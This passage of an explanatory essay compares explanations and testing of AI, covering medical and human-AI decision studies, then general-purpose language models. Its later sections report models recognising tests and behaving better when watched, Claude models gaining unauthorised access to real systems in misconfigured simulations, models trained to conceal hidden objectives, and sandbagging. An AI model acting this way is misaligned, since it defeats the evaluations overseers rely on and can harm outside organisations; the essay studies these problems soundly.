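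Explanations and tests are therefore less opposed than many of the arguments suggest. A test can show that a model fails under some condition, but somebody has to choose the condition, and an explanation can suggest which one to try. It isn't always the best source of ideas. Joseph Janizek, who co-wrote the COVID-19 study, warns that a model may seem to behave well when people look at only a handful of X-rays, and that problems become clear only over many images. Reading about how someone assembled a dataset, or what they trained the model to predict, may take an afternoon and reveal as much.

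### When the true answer comes late or never

Every step of the ladder requires someone to eventually find out the true answer. MASAI's researchers had to wait about two years for the interval cancers to appear. A model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan might take decades to test on new patients, and Anna's bank will never learn whether she would have repaid.

Patil and Heinrichs, in *Verifiability as a Complement to AI Explainability*, propose a way to check individual predictions. They would train a network to predict from a brain scan whether the patient will develop Alzheimer's, which nobody can check yet, along with the patient's age and sex, which the doctor already knows. If the network predicts that a 70-year-old woman is a 40-year-old man, the doctor should distrust its prediction about Alzheimer's too. If it gets both age and sex right, the doctor has somewhat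 more reason to believe that prediction, even without an explanation of how the network works.

They admit that it is hard to choose the extra predictions, and that badly chosen ones could make the main prediction less accurate. The proposal also depends on a network that is wrong about Alzheimer's tending to be wrong about age or sex as well. That is plausible when the scan itself is faulty, for example because the patient moved or the machine was badly adjusted.

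It is much less plausible that such a check would catch shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, which made sex a possible shortcut for diagnosing COVID-19. A network that diagnosed men more often because they were men would still pass a check on sex. Patil and Heinrichs suggest that developers could deal with a known confounder by training the network so that it can't predict the confounder, but then the doctor can't use the same fact as a check. Someone would have to decide in advance whether to treat sex as a sign that the network is working or as a shortcut, and for a disease that is more common in one sex it could be both.

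## Whether explanations improve the decisions people make with AI

Fazelpour argued against London that a less accurate model does not necessarily lead to less accurate decisions. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, makes the same point about medicine, where a clinician usually makes the final decision. A less accurate model could save more patients if clinicians use it better than a more accurate one. The preference for accuracy might then be the "lethal prejudice" that London saw in the preference for readable models.

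Their main reason is *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice even after seeing the algorithm perform well. According to the research they cite, this aversion is most common among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find it opaque. A doctor using a black box could easily fit all three descriptions.

A simple calculation shows how the less accurate model could win. Suppose a clinician working alone is right 75% of the time, and follows a model with accuracy $m$ in a share $f$ of cases. Then

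$$\text{accuracy together} = f \times m + (1 - f) \times 0.75$$

If she follows a 90% accurate black box in 60% of cases and is right in 75% of the rest, her overall accuracy is 0.54 + 0.30, or 84%. If she follows an 87% accurate readable model in 90% of cases, and is again right in 75% of the rest, it is 0.783 + 0.075, or 85.8%. She would have to follow the black box in 72% of cases to match that.

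The formula assumes that whether she follows the advice doesn't depend on whether it is right. Overreliance, which is following a model when it is wrong, breaks this assumption. Suppose she is suspicious of the black box and catches most of its mistakes. She still follows it for 60 of 100 patients, but it is now right about 57 of them instead of 54. She gets 30 of the other 40 right herself, for a total of 87. Suppose also that the readable model's reasons persuade her to follow all 13 of its mistakes. It is then right about only 77 of the 90 patients for whom she follows it. She gets 7.5 of the other 10 right on average, for a total of 84.5. She now does better with the black box, although neither model's accuracy has changed and she follows each as often as before.

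The reply to London therefore depends on how explanations affect people's judgement, which only experiments can show. Hatherley and colleagues accept that it will often be unclear in advance which model would help patients more. Their objection mostly applies to people who would choose a model on accuracy alone, because London's scheme ends with a trial that measures patients' outcomes.

They also argue that designers have reason to build interpretable models even if clinicians' preference for them is a prejudice, because a model has no benefit if nobody uses it. This is sensible advice for a company launching a product, but it is weaker as a general policy because training might persuade clinicians to trust a reliable model.

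### Readable models and apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Some people also saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight inputs, while others did not. The simplest formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

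People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so it was easier to understand in at least that sense. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input black box, and on ordinary apartments nearly everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model. This is evidence against the idea that people follow readable models more, although the participants were laypeople and algorithm aversion is more common among experts.

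The first experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw the formula corrected the prediction less than people who had a black box, even though seeing it should have made the error easier to notice. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

The researchers suspected that people shown the formula had too much to look at and missed how odd the apartment was. Two later experiments support this. When people had to write down their own estimates before they saw the model's, those with the formula were no worse at correcting the model than those with the black box. When a message warned people that the apartment was unusual, they corrected the model more, and the difference between the formula and the black box essentially disappeared. A hospital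 could copy both measures cheaply, whatever kind of model it uses.

The formula did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues find the fault. They chose the three-bathroom apartment because the formula showed that the model overpriced bathrooms. They were looking for weaknesses in the model, as the pneumonia team had done, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another. Readable models may be very useful to auditors and still do little for everyday users.

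### Explanations of wrong advice

By 2020, many studies had reported that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people follow its advice more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand the explanation.

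*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a more recent medical study, has a similar problem. It reports a benefit from explanations but included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so it could not have detected overreliance.

Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT. Some participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer, and for LSAT questions, it was a short written argument.

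On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw the usual explanation were right 88% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. The other tasks showed the same pattern, and highlights chosen by a person didn't improve accuracy either.

This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the LSAT, one of the researchers had written a supporting argument for every wrong option, so people who got bad advice also got a plausible argument for it. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because the AI's mistakes were on reviews that most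 people found easy.

They also tried showing people the case for the AI's second choice whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, as intended, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate. Doubting the AI is not enough, because a person who rejects its answer still has to find the right one.

### Clinicians with a biased model

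In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each was meant to assess two patients without AI, three with a standard model, and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the participants also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

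Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline, in percentage points:

| | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, with explanation | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

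The biased model did more damage without explanations (second-to-last row) than with them (last row), although people sometimes quote the last row as if explanations had caused the harm. Explanations recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, but the confidence interval for this improvement runs from −2.7 to +7.2, so they may have made no difference or even done slight harm. Even with explanations, clinicians using the biased model did much worse than clinicians with no AI.

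University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations revealed the bias by showing that the model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. DeGrave and colleagues made good use of similar clues, but they could follow them up with experiments. A clinician diagnosing a single patient may not realise what a highlighted bone means.

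Other studies of clinicians have also found little extra benefit from explanations:

- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the important pixels. The last increase was not significant. The review rated only eight studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.
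- In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs. The AI's suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but adding an explanation did not increase that influence. How useful the doctors said the explanations were had no correlation with whether the explanations affected what they prescribed.

The finding about usefulness is another reason to doubt the favourable answers in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues. People may sincerely say an explanation was useful when it did not change what they did.

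### When people and models do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

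What did matter was who was better at the task to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced its performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments in which an AI with the same accuracy, 73%, helped people with different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
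|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. That would explain why explanations make so little difference, since a person needs some skill at the task to tell a good reason from a bad one.

The results behind these averages vary widely. The finding about explanations is also fairly indirect, because it comes from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways. But *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites another meta-analysis that found no additional effect of explanations over predictions alone.

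The results pose a problem for both London and Hatherley and colleagues. In the clinician calculation, the black box alone would have been right 90% of the time, more often than either combination. If accuracy were all that mattered, the hospital should let it decide. Law, ethics or the risk of rare disasters may rule that out, and then it makes sense to compare the combinations with the clinician alone. But a hospital that keeps a person in charge for these reasons should not assume that the person also makes the decisions more accurate.

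### Explanations in plain language

Most of these experiments used highlighted words, maps of pixels or lists of inputs, which people may find hard to interpret. Language models can explain an answer in ordinary sentences, which people might understand better.

Mishra and colleagues tested explanations of this sort on 240 people who were judging the prices of used cars. Their AI combined separate assessments of each car's photographs and specifications. Written explanations made people more accurate, but only because people agreed more often with the AI, which was right in 75% of cases. They did not get better at telling its good advice from its bad advice.

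The researchers also showed some participants the two separate assessments. They had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether the assessments agreed or not. But people followed the AI more when they saw the assessments agree and didn't change their behaviour when they saw them disagree, so the extra information about how the AI had reached its answer mainly persuaded people to follow it.

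*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reported similar results for decisions about tutoring. Explanations that combined written reasons with highlighting helped modestly, but in most conditions people using the AI were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time. Novices followed the AI's advice more readily than others did, which raised their overall accuracy but also made them more likely to accept its mistakes.

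*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a clear benefit from explanations on LSAT logic questions. People who saw a language model's explanations were the most accurate and recovered most often from the AI's errors, ahead of those who saw expert explanations or probabilities. On visual puzzles, where people had to work out the pattern in a grid of shapes, the same kind of explanation helped no more than the AI's answer alone.

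This seems to conflict with Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations gave no benefit on the LSAT. One possible reason is that their explanations were at most two sentences long, which left readers little reasoning to check. Readers can compare a written argument with the question line by line, but a description of a visual pattern may be harder to check than the pattern itself.

Researchers have also begun to train language models to write explanations that improve decisions rather than merely sound good. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trial in which 1,277 people used explanations from several differently trained or prompted models to decide whether a person or an AI wrote a text.

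### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that a person and an AI together will do better than either alone only to the extent that the AI's explanation lets the person check its answer. Showing how the AI reached the answer is usually not enough.

Their best example is a maze. A person has to decide whether an AI is right that there is a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, she can only trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the route, she can trace it in a few seconds, accept the answer if the route is clear, and solve the maze herself only if the route runs through a wall. This works even if the AI is less accurate than she is. The check can only confirm the AI's answer, though, because a route that runs through a wall doesn't prove that there is no other route.

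Highlighting the words behind an AI's judgement of a film review works much less well. Suppose the AI calls a review positive and highlights its opening, where the reviewer raves about the special effects, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. A person has to read the whole review to discover that, as she would have had to do without the highlighting. Highlighting is very useful, though, when the question is where Einstein was born and the highlighted sentence, from a source she trusts, gives Ulm as his birthplace.

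Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanation let people check the AI's answer in five of these, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true of only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when shown the AI's answers and confidence without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the results themselves and could see how each study had turned out. Predictions made in advance would be better evidence, and they offer one: if the question is which of three exits is nearest, drawing the shortest route to one exit won't help, but drawing the shortest routes to all three will.

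The theory suggests that explanations will do little for many of the decisions that people most want explained. Nobody can check today whether a prisoner will be arrested again within two years, however clear the reasons for the prediction are. Medical diagnoses can often be only partly checked. If an AI says that a scan shows lung cancer but highlights something outside the lung, the doctor learns that its reasoning is bad, but the patient may still have cancer. The doctor still has to make the diagnosis herself, so the explanation saves her no work.

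Faithfulness matters less on this view, at least for a single decision. The drawn route through the maze lets a person check the program's answer, even if the program found it by a method unlike tracing a line. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may be needed to find faults in a model or audit it.

Fok and Weld also object to how researchers usually measure overreliance. Suppose two loan applications are identical, an AI recommends approving both, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. By the usual definition, a lender who followed the advice relied on the AI appropriately in one case and too much in the other, although she had no way to tell the cases apart. Fok and Weld would call her reliance appropriate if she could expect the AI to do better than she would. This definition is fairer to the person using the AI, and under it, some of the overreliance in these experiments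 may have been reasonable decisions that turned out badly.

### The value of an explanation for a decision

When an experiment finds that an explanation didn't help, the explanation may have been bad, people may have used it badly, or there may have been nothing for any explanation to add. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to tell these apart. Researchers should first state the decision that the explanation is for, including the possible actions, the facts that are uncertain, and a score for each combination of the two. An explanation is then worth however much it raises the average score:

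$$\text{behavioural value} = B_{\text{with}} - B_{\text{without}}$$

where $B$ is the average score of people's decisions with or without the explanation. To judge whether this value is large or small, they compare it with the most that information about individual cases could be worth:

$$\text{theoretic value} = R_X - R_\varnothing$$

Here $R_\varnothing$ is the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows only how common each outcome is, and $R_X$ is the score of one who also makes perfect use of everything known about each case.

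One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and no biopsy scores 0.5, so a biopsy is worthwhile only if the chance of disease is above 50%. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 40% of patients have the disease, and that a careful reading of their scans would divide them into two equal groups, with risks of 70% and 10%. Without looking at the scans, the best policy is never to do a biopsy, which scores 0.5. With perfect use of the scans, the doctor does biopsies on only the high-risk group, for an average score of (0.7 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.6.

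Real doctors will be somewhere in between. Suppose they do biopsies on 80% of the high-risk group and 20% of the low-risk group, and that an explanation improves these figures to 90% and 10%:

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best policy without the scans | 0.50 |
| Doctors without the explanation | 0.54 |
| Doctors with the explanation | 0.57 |
| Perfect use of the scans | 0.60 |

The explanation raised the doctors' scores by 0.03, half of the 0.06 they could have gained at most. If they had already been scoring 0.59 without it, no explanation could have helped much, and a trial result of no effect would have been little evidence about the explanation's quality.

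Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from explanations like LIME's or SHAP's. The software computes them from the case and the model's prediction, so they add no new information. They can help real people only because people don't use all the information in front of them. In the maze, for example, a person could work out the route without help, but seeing it drawn saves them from searching.

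The method helps explain why the results of earlier experiments differ. For the book and beer reviews, Guo and colleagues found that the explanations added almost no useful information to people's own judgements. Researchers could have discovered this beforehand by asking a small group to judge the reviews without explanations. For fake hotel reviews, where people were barely better than chance, highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights explain nothing, so most of the benefit may have come from something else, such as people becoming more willing to follow a model that was much better than they were at the task.

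Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation can improve decisions even if it doesn't let people check the answer. For instance, a doctor warned that a model is often wrong about a certain type of patient can't tell from the warning whether the model is wrong about this one, but she might rely more on what she has noticed herself. This seems right, and the warnings about unusual apartments worked in a similar way. Fok and Weld's theory may still be a good guide to which explanations of individual answers will help most.

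The method works only if the score includes everything that matters. A reader of Jessica Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagined an AI that accurately advises a student not to major in physics because she will probably regret it, and explains that the department mistreats women. Some students might then choose physics out of indignation, and the explanation would have made their decisions worse by the AI's measure of regret. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover such cases, where the explanation reveals that the score leaves out something the person cares about.

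## AI systems whose tests may not predict their behaviour

The models in those experiments each did one job, such as judging beer reviews or reading X-rays. A general-purpose language model, such as Claude or GPT, attempts almost anything people ask for. It might summarise a contract for one user and, working as an agent, spend hours changing another user's software. This variety makes it much harder to verify, because the calculations of how many cases a test needs assume a random sample of the cases the model will meet, and nobody can sample tasks that people haven't thought of yet.

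Many of the outputs also have no known right answer. Two competent lawyers may disagree about whether a summary of a contract is fair, and a company that follows a model's business plan never finds out what the other plans would have earned. Developers therefore get people or other models to grade these outputs, but the grade depends on who gives it. The critics made the same complaint about explanations, so for these tasks accuracy loses part of the advantage they claimed for it.

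Unlike the input to an X-ray network, the input to a language model often contains clues that the model is being tested, such as an invented company name, an oddly tidy problem, or an opportunity to cheat that seems too convenient. If the model's outputs depend on those clues, it can behave well in every test and badly in use. This is a kind of distribution shift. Testers can prepare for most shifts, such as a new scanner, by collecting more varied data, but here the tests themselves cause the shift.

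Suppose a model does something harmful in a share $p$ of real tasks, recognises a share $r$ of tests, and behaves perfectly in every test it recognises. Testers then see harm at a rate of only $(1-r)p$. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below some limit, they need about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{(1-r)\,p}$$

tests without a failure, with $p$ set at the limit. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the earlier figure of 30,000 tests holds only if the model never recognises one. It rises to 300,000 if the model recognises 90% of them, and to 3 million if it recognises 99%. If it recognises them all, no number is enough. The testers don't know $r$ either, so they can't tell which of these situations they are in.

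### Evidence that models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now old, reached an AUC of 0.83, while people reached 0.92. The experiment shows that a model can tell the difference when asked, but not that it does so unprompted or acts on it.

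Better evidence comes from *system cards*, the documents in which laboratories describe how they tested a new model. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, describes an assessment by Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary runs. But the model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not think the runs were much evidence about the model's *alignment*, meaning whether it pursues what its developers intend.

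Two experiments from 2025 suggest that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. After OpenAI and Apollo trained models not to take covert actions, such as hiding a mistake from the user, the models took such actions far less often, but they also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered how much the models' written reasoning dwelt on this possibility, the models took covert actions less often the more they suspected a test. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests. Anthropic's researchers weakened the patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent the idea of a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

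A model may respond to clues that it is being tested without mentioning them, so counting its remarks about tests can't establish how often it recognises one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that this kind of awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Models also make the opposite mistake of treating a real environment as a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured it, so they had real internet access. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence of this. A clean record in such simulations would have been hard to interpret, since the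 models' behaviour depended partly on whether they believed their surroundings were real, and they could be wrong either way.

The company's first search for the incidents covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that turned out to include the fourth case. A second search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious.

### A proof that nobody had read

It doesn't matter whether a system recognises a test when somebody can check each output separately, as with the route through the maze. The same can be true of mathematical proofs. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that somebody has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Checking takes so many steps that people generally leave it to a computer program, the most popular of which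 is Lean.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude and published it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines of it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed eight days earlier for any proof of this kind:

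| Question | How people answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement, or only something similar? | Two independent tools compared the two and found them identical |
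| Does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, also accepted the proof |

Two of the checkers have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming set theory is sound. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also looked for hidden assumptions and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the announcement, another group at Anthropic posted a version that passed the same kinds of checks and was about 76,000 lines long, less than 0.5% of the original length.

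None of this required anyone to trust Claude or know how it had found the proof, which was correct even though nobody had read it through. A more readable proof would not have been safer. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a Stanford mathematician posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that an expert had been reading Masullo's proof for months, but readers using AI models reported problems within about eight hours. According to McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, about ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the proof fails because the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

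Many mathematicians were still unhappy. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no human could claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The certification, which came out a few hours after the statement, largely answers the doubt about correctness but doesn't help anyone understand the proof. Buzzard, whose questions the checkers had used, said: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

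De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs are special because a mathematician can in principle go through one herself and believe the result without taking anyone's word for it. Someone who relies on Lean has to trust software instead, though this takes less trust than believing an expert because anyone with enough computing power can rerun the checks. Rubinstein published his scripts for doing so, but running them doesn't teach anyone number theory.

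Mathematicians have separately started trying to understand the AI-assisted proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks it as the least "digested" of three new AI-assisted results. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he wrote with AI models, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but does not yet prove any of them outright. People can evidently come to understand some such proofs, since Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that experts had unpacked an AI proof of a weaker result.

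The Riemann proof is about the best possible case for verification without explanation, but few other outputs resemble it. Mathematicians had agreed on a short, exact statement of what they wanted, and the checkers went through every step. Even in mathematics, a check covers only what someone has stated formally. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof for one of OpenAI's results did not match the written proof, so checking the code gave no evidence that the written argument was right.

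Other outputs vary in how easily they can be checked. A reader can look up a quotation in seconds. A programmer can run a model's code, but it may still fail on an input she didn't try. Checking a summary of a long contract requires reading the contract, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. Nobody has written a standard for accepting a month of an agent's work that is as exact as Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

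### The case for looking inside

*Mechanistic interpretability* research tries to identify the computations inside a neural network that produce its behaviour. The hope is that people could check these computations where they can't check each output. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the best-known advocate of this research, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers grow language models more than they build them, so nobody designed the mechanisms inside. A model that had learned to deceive people would also be hard to catch by its outputs, since it would try to make them look innocent. Amodei wants something like an MRI scan for models that would reveal such tendencies directly, and he set the goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027. He asks other laboratories to invest more in this research. He also asks governments to restrict exports of advanced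 chips, so that interpretability has time to catch up, and to require companies to disclose their safety practices.

Much of his optimism came from *sparse autoencoders*. At any point in its calculation, a language model holds a long list of numbers, $x$. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite the list as a sum

$$x \approx \sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i\, d_i$$

where there are more patterns $d_i$ than numbers in the list, but nearly all the $a_i$ are zero for any particular input. Researchers call the patterns *features*, and many of them seem to stand for something recognisable, such as a famous bridge or a mistake in a program. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million in one medium-sized model, and guessed that even a small model might contain a billion.

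Finding recognisable features inside a model is not yet evidence of what it will do. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could itself serve as a test, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

A *falsifiable* claim lets developers debug a known fault, because it specifies how changing a certain component will change the behaviour. In one study of knee X-rays, a network estimated concepts chosen by medical experts, then used those estimates to grade arthritis. When experts corrected the estimates, the grades improved significantly.

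*Reproducible* claims are necessary for finding faults that don't show in the output. Suppose a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine *el doctor*. Spanish requires a gender, so the output is acceptable, but the masculine form might come from a learned association between doctors and men. A researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine form. If every doctor in her data is a man and every man is a doctor, she can't tell whether the neuron represents "doctor", which would suggest bias, or "male", which wouldn't. To find out, she has to test her interpretation on other inputs, such as female doctors or men with other jobs.

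Interpretability is *predictive* if it shows in advance which inputs will make a model fail. Some language models learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another using only one of the two. Researchers found this through trial and error with new test sets. Lee and colleagues hope that analysing a model's internals could reveal such shortcuts without anyone guessing them first.

This is a good standard, but the argument depends on meeting it, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that current methods often don't. Changing one feature tends to affect several behaviours. The same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features may appear to explain the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. In one study, a feature that seemed to control whether a model refused requests came from data formatted as conversations, and it stopped working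 on ordinary web text. A monitor built on that feature would have had the same weakness as an X-ray model that fails at a different hospital. Researchers also have to rule out "dead salmon" findings, which appear even in networks with random weights.

### The case against relying on it

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability research has produced little of practical use in about a decade, which they consider long enough to judge it. They think this result should be expected because a large model is a complex system, like the weather, and there may be no account of its parts that is both short enough to understand and close to the truth. In one of their examples, researchers at Google DeepMind worked for months to explain how a model answers multiple-choice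 questions. When the researchers changed the format of the questions slightly, the explanation accounted for only part of what the model did.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still favour studying a model's internals, but from the top down. Researchers would look for patterns of activity across the whole network that accompany a property such as honesty, and learn to detect or change them without tracing every component.

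Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, is a more surprising critic. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that neither internal analysis nor testing will make anyone highly confident that a very capable model is safe. Tools such as sparse autoencoders describe a model's activity with errors, which could hide what matters, so a researcher who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. Tests can also fail, because a capable model may recognise them. Nanda would still use both methods, expecting them to fail in different cases. He also suggests using internal analysis to improve ordinary tests, for example by suppressing a model's internal representation of being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

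Meanwhile, his team had compared methods for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, a task with a measurable result. Simple *linear probes*, which multiply a model's internal numbers by learned weights and add up the results, worked very well, even on kinds of request missing from their training data. Probes that used a few features from a sparse autoencoder did noticeably worse on those new kinds of request. In March 2025 the team announced that it would make sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December it went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends choosing a problem that matters for safety, finding a task on which progress is measurable, and trying the simplest method first.

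Critics of explainability could take this as support, because it means judging research on internals by its results rather than by how much anyone feels they understand. But a probe is also a predictive model, so testing it on held-out cases raises the same difficulties. To train and test a probe for deception, researchers need examples in which they know a model is deceiving someone. They can instruct a model to lie, but the deception they fear would be spontaneous and might look different inside the network.

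Amodei, Nanda, and Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. They all want people to examine models' internals, and they differ mostly about whether people can understand the parts and how much anyone could safely conclude from finding nothing wrong.

### Looking for a planted fault

Researchers can test what internal analysis can do by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever its automated graders would reward, including behaviour they rewarded by mistake, and to conceal this. Of the four teams that investigated, the three that could examine the model's internals and its training data identified the fault, while the one that could only converse with the model did not.

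The experiment can't show how much studying the model's internals contributed to the successful teams' results, though people sometimes present it as a victory for interpretability. Some of them did make good use of sparse autoencoders, but the successful teams also had two advantages over the team that failed, and searching the training data yielded strong clues as well.

*AuditBench* (2026) allows a fairer comparison between tools that examine a model's internals and tools that use only its outputs. It consists of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or a secret political loyalty, and not to disclose it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools that examined internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used only outputs, especially those in which another model wrote many varied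 prompts for the model under investigation. Some tools that had performed well when tested alone did not help the agent find more hidden behaviours. Some methods of training a behaviour into a model also made it much harder to find.

In a blind test by the UK's AI Security Institute, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), some models deliberately did worse than they could on tests of ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A separate team tried to identify these models but couldn't do so reliably. Methods that used only the models' outputs failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that used the models' internals seemed more promising at first but also failed. Briefly training the models on a correct example brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

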